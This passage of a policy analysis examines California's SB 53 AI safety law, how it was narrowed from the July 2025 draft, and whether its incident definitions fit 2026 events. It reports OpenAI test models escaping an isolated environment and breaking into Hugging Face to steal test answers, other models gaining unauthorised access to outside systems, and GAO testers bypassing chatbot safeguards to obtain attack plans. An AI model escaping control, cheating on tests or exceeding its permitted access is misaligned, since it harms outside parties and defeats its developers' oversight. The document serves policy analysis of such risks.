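The July draft did not have this gap. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that he was adding disclosure rules, based on the expert group's advice, to a bill that already covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that this draft counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and let harm add up across a "single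 incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

By 5 September, Wiener had lowered the threshold to more than 50 people, moved cyberattacks into the clause on autonomous conduct, and cut the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". Without that phrase, if a model acting on its own attacked 40 companies and did $50 million of damage to each, a court might see 40 separate incidents, each far below $1 billion, even though the total damage would be $2 billion.

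The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists other changes lawmakers made to narrow the bill and meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential. They also dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, which weakened the "verify" half of the expert group's advice. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying.

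Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "critical safety incident", the kind of event that developers must report to the state. In July this included any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, other than in a test designed to provoke it. The enacted version covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
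- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception of the kind described in the July draft, but only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53 until someone was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. SB 53 is also inconsistent, because its whistleblower chapter separately defines a critical safety incident to include a theft of weights that leads only to property damage.

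The expert group advised starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields had left regulators with too many unhelpful reports. But it also noted that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses, and the theft of a frontier model's weights is among the most serious near misses the law could have covered.

### What the definition triggers

SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how it has assessed the risk from using its models internally,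 every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

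SB 53 creates no duty of care and does not forbid the release of any model, though ordinary negligence law still applies. A company whose tests found a serious catastrophic risk could release the model without breaking SB 53, as long as it followed its own framework and published an honest summary. The July draft would at least have required the company to explain why it released the model.

This is why SB 53 can work with less agreement about how plausible the harms are. SB 1047 would have required a developer, and eventually perhaps a court, to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, and a mistake could have kept a useful model off the market or allowed the release of a dangerous one. Under SB 53, a company that thinks the risks are imaginary can say so in its framework, run its tests and publish the results, losing only some staff time if it is right. The American Enterprise Institute's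 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The published assessments should also give both sides of the dispute better evidence.

A weakness of SB 53 is that each company chooses its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. A developer that doubts the risks could set them so high that no model ever reaches them. If the harms are close, publishing a summary of a risk reduces it only by embarrassing the company or alerting someone who can act.

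SB 53 also kept the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most. It defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. Its revenue test goes against the advice of Newsom's own experts, who cautioned that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss small companies with powerful models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. But SB 53 drops SB 1047's minimum training cost, and it counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards the 10^26 total. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the Legislature can make them.

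### Supporters, opponents and other states

Anthropic, which had only cautiously favoured SB 1047, supported SB 53 outright. Its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also said that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. As with SB 1047, the bill would require little change from Anthropic, which said it already worked this way. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and safety groups including the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research backed it.

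OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, which had all opposed SB 1047, are not on the committee's September list of supporters and opponents. They may not have been neutral, since companies can also work through trade associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted further amendments. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued, fairly, that the state should regulate according to a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error, though under the law the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

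According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears that too many rules will slow development. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that an executive order could lead to challenges to the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

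Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 when the legislature first passed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, regardless of revenue, and banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses a $500 million revenue threshold like California's, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

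## Have later events borne out the fears, and do the definitions fit them?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By early December, no publicly known event attributed to AI had reached the scale of harm in either bill's definition. No known attack using a model had killed or seriously injured dozens of people, and none had caused a documented $500 million in damage. But models had become able to do much of what SB 1047's supporters feared, especially in hacking. SB 53's reporting rules also did not cover the worst incident of the year.

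### Weapons

There is less evidence on weapons than on hacking. The clearest sign of change is still Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This marked a change in what a developer was willing to vouch for, but failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than observing it. The decision also does not show whether a novice could do the laboratory work, a question the 2024 studies left open.

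California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, refers to several "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". The order names no person, product or pathogen, and does not indicate how far anyone got. Attempts show that some people want such weapons and expect a chatbot to help. They are not evidence of uplift, because a person whose requests were all refused has still made an attempt.

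Neither bill would have counted a failed attempt as the harm it was meant to prevent, but they differ on when warning signs must be reported. If a model's safeguards failed and it gave a would-be attacker real help, but the police caught the attacker in time, SB 1047 might have required a report, because a critical failure of controls could count as an AI safety incident. SB 53 requires a report of help with a weapon only once a catastrophic risk has materialised, which on the natural reading would be too late to prevent the harm.

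### Cyberattacks

The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser in controlled tests. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Anthropic announced these results in April 2026 and kept the model from the general public, giving selected companies early access so they could repair their software first.

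Four months later, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra had crossed a critical threshold in the company's own safety policy and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until stronger security was in place (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic had predicted in August 2024 that serious misuse might be one to three years away. For hacking ability, at least, that forecast has proved more accurate than LeCun's charge that the bill's supporters had a distorted view of what AI would soon do.

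The same abilities can also help attackers. The California State Assembly's paper warned that AI lets malicious actors find and exploit weaknesses at unprecedented speed, though it did not estimate how many were doing so.

That speed matters in judging uplift. Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that the attackers would have succeeded without its model, only more slowly. That argument weakens as the attacks multiply, because a gang that can attack a hundred utilities in the time it once needed for one has gained a material advantage, even if it has learned no new techniques.

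SB 53's definition fits AI-assisted cyberattacks poorly because it excludes those that a person directs. SB 1047 would have covered some of these, if they struck critical infrastructure and did enough damage. Neither law would add together the losses caused by unrelated criminals, even if AI-assisted cybercrime cost billions in total.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. To find the limits of that ability, staff had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters that block dangerous activity in the public product. The test ran in an isolated environment without direct internet access.

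According to the account OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems and took the answers from a production database. OpenAI found no sign of a wider aim and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In an update a week later, it disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on other services.

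Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted by the California State Assembly. The company concluded that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but that the models found gaps in its defences much faster than any person could. Its security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

OpenAI first treated the episode mainly as a security failure. By September, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the break-in to misalignment, meaning the models pursued the task in ways OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI called this the most severe activity of its kind it had found from its models.

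After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. A misconfigured test environment had let those models reach the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Meta had also disclosed an incident, and that Reuters had uncovered one from May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

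### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). All four kinds of critical safety incident listed in SB 53 concern frontier models, which the law defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This section assumes that both models meet that definition.

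Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's account describes models taking test answers from a database but mentions no stolen frontier weights and nobody hurt, so this part of the definition plainly does not apply.

The category of harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised is a closer fit. The models carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, so their conduct matches two of the behaviours in SB 53's definition. The definition is unmet only because the harm was too small. Money spent on better security does not count as damage to property, though OpenAI complained that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

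Loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had clearly lost control of the models, so whether the incident was reportable depends only on whether it killed or injured someone. If the test answers had been on a hospital's server and the intrusion had injured a patient by interrupting treatment, OpenAI would have had to report the same behaviour within 15 days.

It is arguable whether the last kind applies. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. KQED, a public broadcaster, reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion applies only to tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its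 test to see whether a model could exploit software, which is not obviously the same as testing whether it would escape and cheat.

It is harder to say whether the models deceived OpenAI at all. Breaking through a barrier is not necessarily deception, but cheating on a test does mislead the person who set it. The models also used stolen credentials, which is a kind of impersonation, although OpenAI's example of this involves Hugging Face's servers rather than its own. The case for reporting is stronger on increased risk, because OpenAI itself concluded that abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems. A cautious lawyer might have advised reporting, but a company that did not report would have had a respectable defence.

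SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours of learning of it, provided the models also met its $100 million cost threshold. The bill required a report when a covered model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request, and the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI had asked the models to hack only inside the test, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. The failure of the isolated environment would probably also have been reportable, with or without an injury, as a critical failure of technical controls.

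OpenAI could have replied that the event revealed a danger without increasing it, because the models were just as capable the day before. A court would probably have rejected this argument. Almost any failure reveals something that was already there, so the reporting duty would have covered very little on that reading.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in, though. It banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it exempted evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The bill also required developers to protect their models and build in a way to shut them down. Those requirements might have led to a better-sealed test environment, but OpenAI already thought its environment was highly isolated.

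OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the incident eight days after the intrusion ended. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so this is weak evidence of how companies behave when no outsider has noticed an incident. KQED points out that officials cannot tell how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that kept quiet. A reporting duty would only partly solve this, because developers cannot report incidents they have not detected, and Anthropic found its three cases only when it looked for them.

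### Attacks with ordinary weapons

In spring 2026, testers from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) bypassed the safeguards of four common chatbots and obtained feasible plans for mass-casualty bombings and attacks on the power grid by conventional means (GAO, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026).

Neither law's weapons clause covers conventional explosives or guns, and a physical attack on the grid would not count as a cyberattack under either law. SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms might have covered a bombing with mass casualties, but the Attorney General would have had to show that the model materially enabled it and that an ordinary person could not reasonably have got the same information elsewhere. Much of the information used to plan a bombing is public, so the case would have depended on whether a plan the model put together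 from it counted as new information.

SB 53 has no catch-all, so a bombing that a person plans with a chatbot is outside its definition, however many people die. The best reason for leaving such attacks out is that people committed them long before chatbots existed, so a model probably adds less to them than to a biological attack. But SB 53 already deals with cases where the model added little, because it separately requires the developer's model to have contributed materially to the harm.

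### Capable models below the threshold

Both laws' definitions start at 10^26 training operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, and writes that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on those estimates could easily have assumed that SB 53 covered models it did not.

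In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that only a few models were thought to exceed the threshold, but it expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. Most of Anthropic's releases over the following year did not cross it. Carnegie also noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

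A company with high enough revenue has to publish a safety framework if it has trained even one frontier model. But the duties to publish risk assessments at release and to report incidents apply only to frontier models. If a Claude model below the compute threshold escaped from a test and injured someone, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to tell the state, even though the incident would meet the injury requirement.

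This supports Newsom's argument in the veto message that compute is a poor measure of danger. It gives less support to his worry about small, specialised models, since the Claude models are general-purpose and hardly small. It also counts against the law he signed, which uses a compute threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover these models for a while, but it would also cover more harmless ones, and better algorithms would eventually allow developers to train dangerous models below the new threshold too.

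Replacing compute with another single measure also has problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan is interested in this but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. A law that relied on loss alone could miss hacking skills learned in that stage.

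### How California responded

Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both bills, called it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. His July 2025 draft would have come closer to covering it, because it made deception of the developer reportable without requiring proof of a materially increased catastrophic risk. It would still have left open whether the models had deceived anyone.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This only partly addresses the gap that the incidents of 2026 exposed in what covered developers must report, because the annual review that begins in 2027 concerns which models and developers the law covers.

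OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity throughout development. Compulsory monitoring would help because reporting rules cannot make developers look for incidents.

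Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, objected that large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors can. OpenAI would clearly benefit from rules that only it could afford to follow. The objection is stronger against proposals that would cover every developer than against duties limited to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's main duties are, because those companies can pay for monitoring.

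Newsom's September order asked state officials to study several changes but did not itself impose any of them on developers. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outside experts regularly checking that it works. Others included placing independent reviewers inside the largest developers' laboratories and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control of the kind reported that summer. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability, outside audits and reports of safety incidents.

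The officials' recommendations came out on 18 November. They go further than the order, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident. In an emergency, the state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The release cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

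Safety advocates welcomed the plan. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the report "excellent", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But applying baseline standards to all developers would expose the plan to Kimura's objection about cost. The plan's shutdown power, like SB 1047's, also could not reach downloaded copies of open-weight models.

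*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, warns more generally that AI changes so quickly that acting too early can lock in rules that do not work, while waiting can leave the public exposed. Ziosi and colleagues still want California to make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Given this trade-off, wider reporting is the easiest of the proposals to defend, since it imposes little burden compared with a shutdown power or a cap on research and produces the evidence needed to judge the others. A state office can read a few dozen reports a year, so the 2025 expert group's worry about too many unhelpful ones is a weak objection here.

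None of the November recommendations is law yet. Newsom signed two related bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. His order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the application rules for SB 813. The wider incident definition, compulsory outside testing, the shutdown power and the cap on self-improvement would need new legislation. The Legislature's 2026 session has ended (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.
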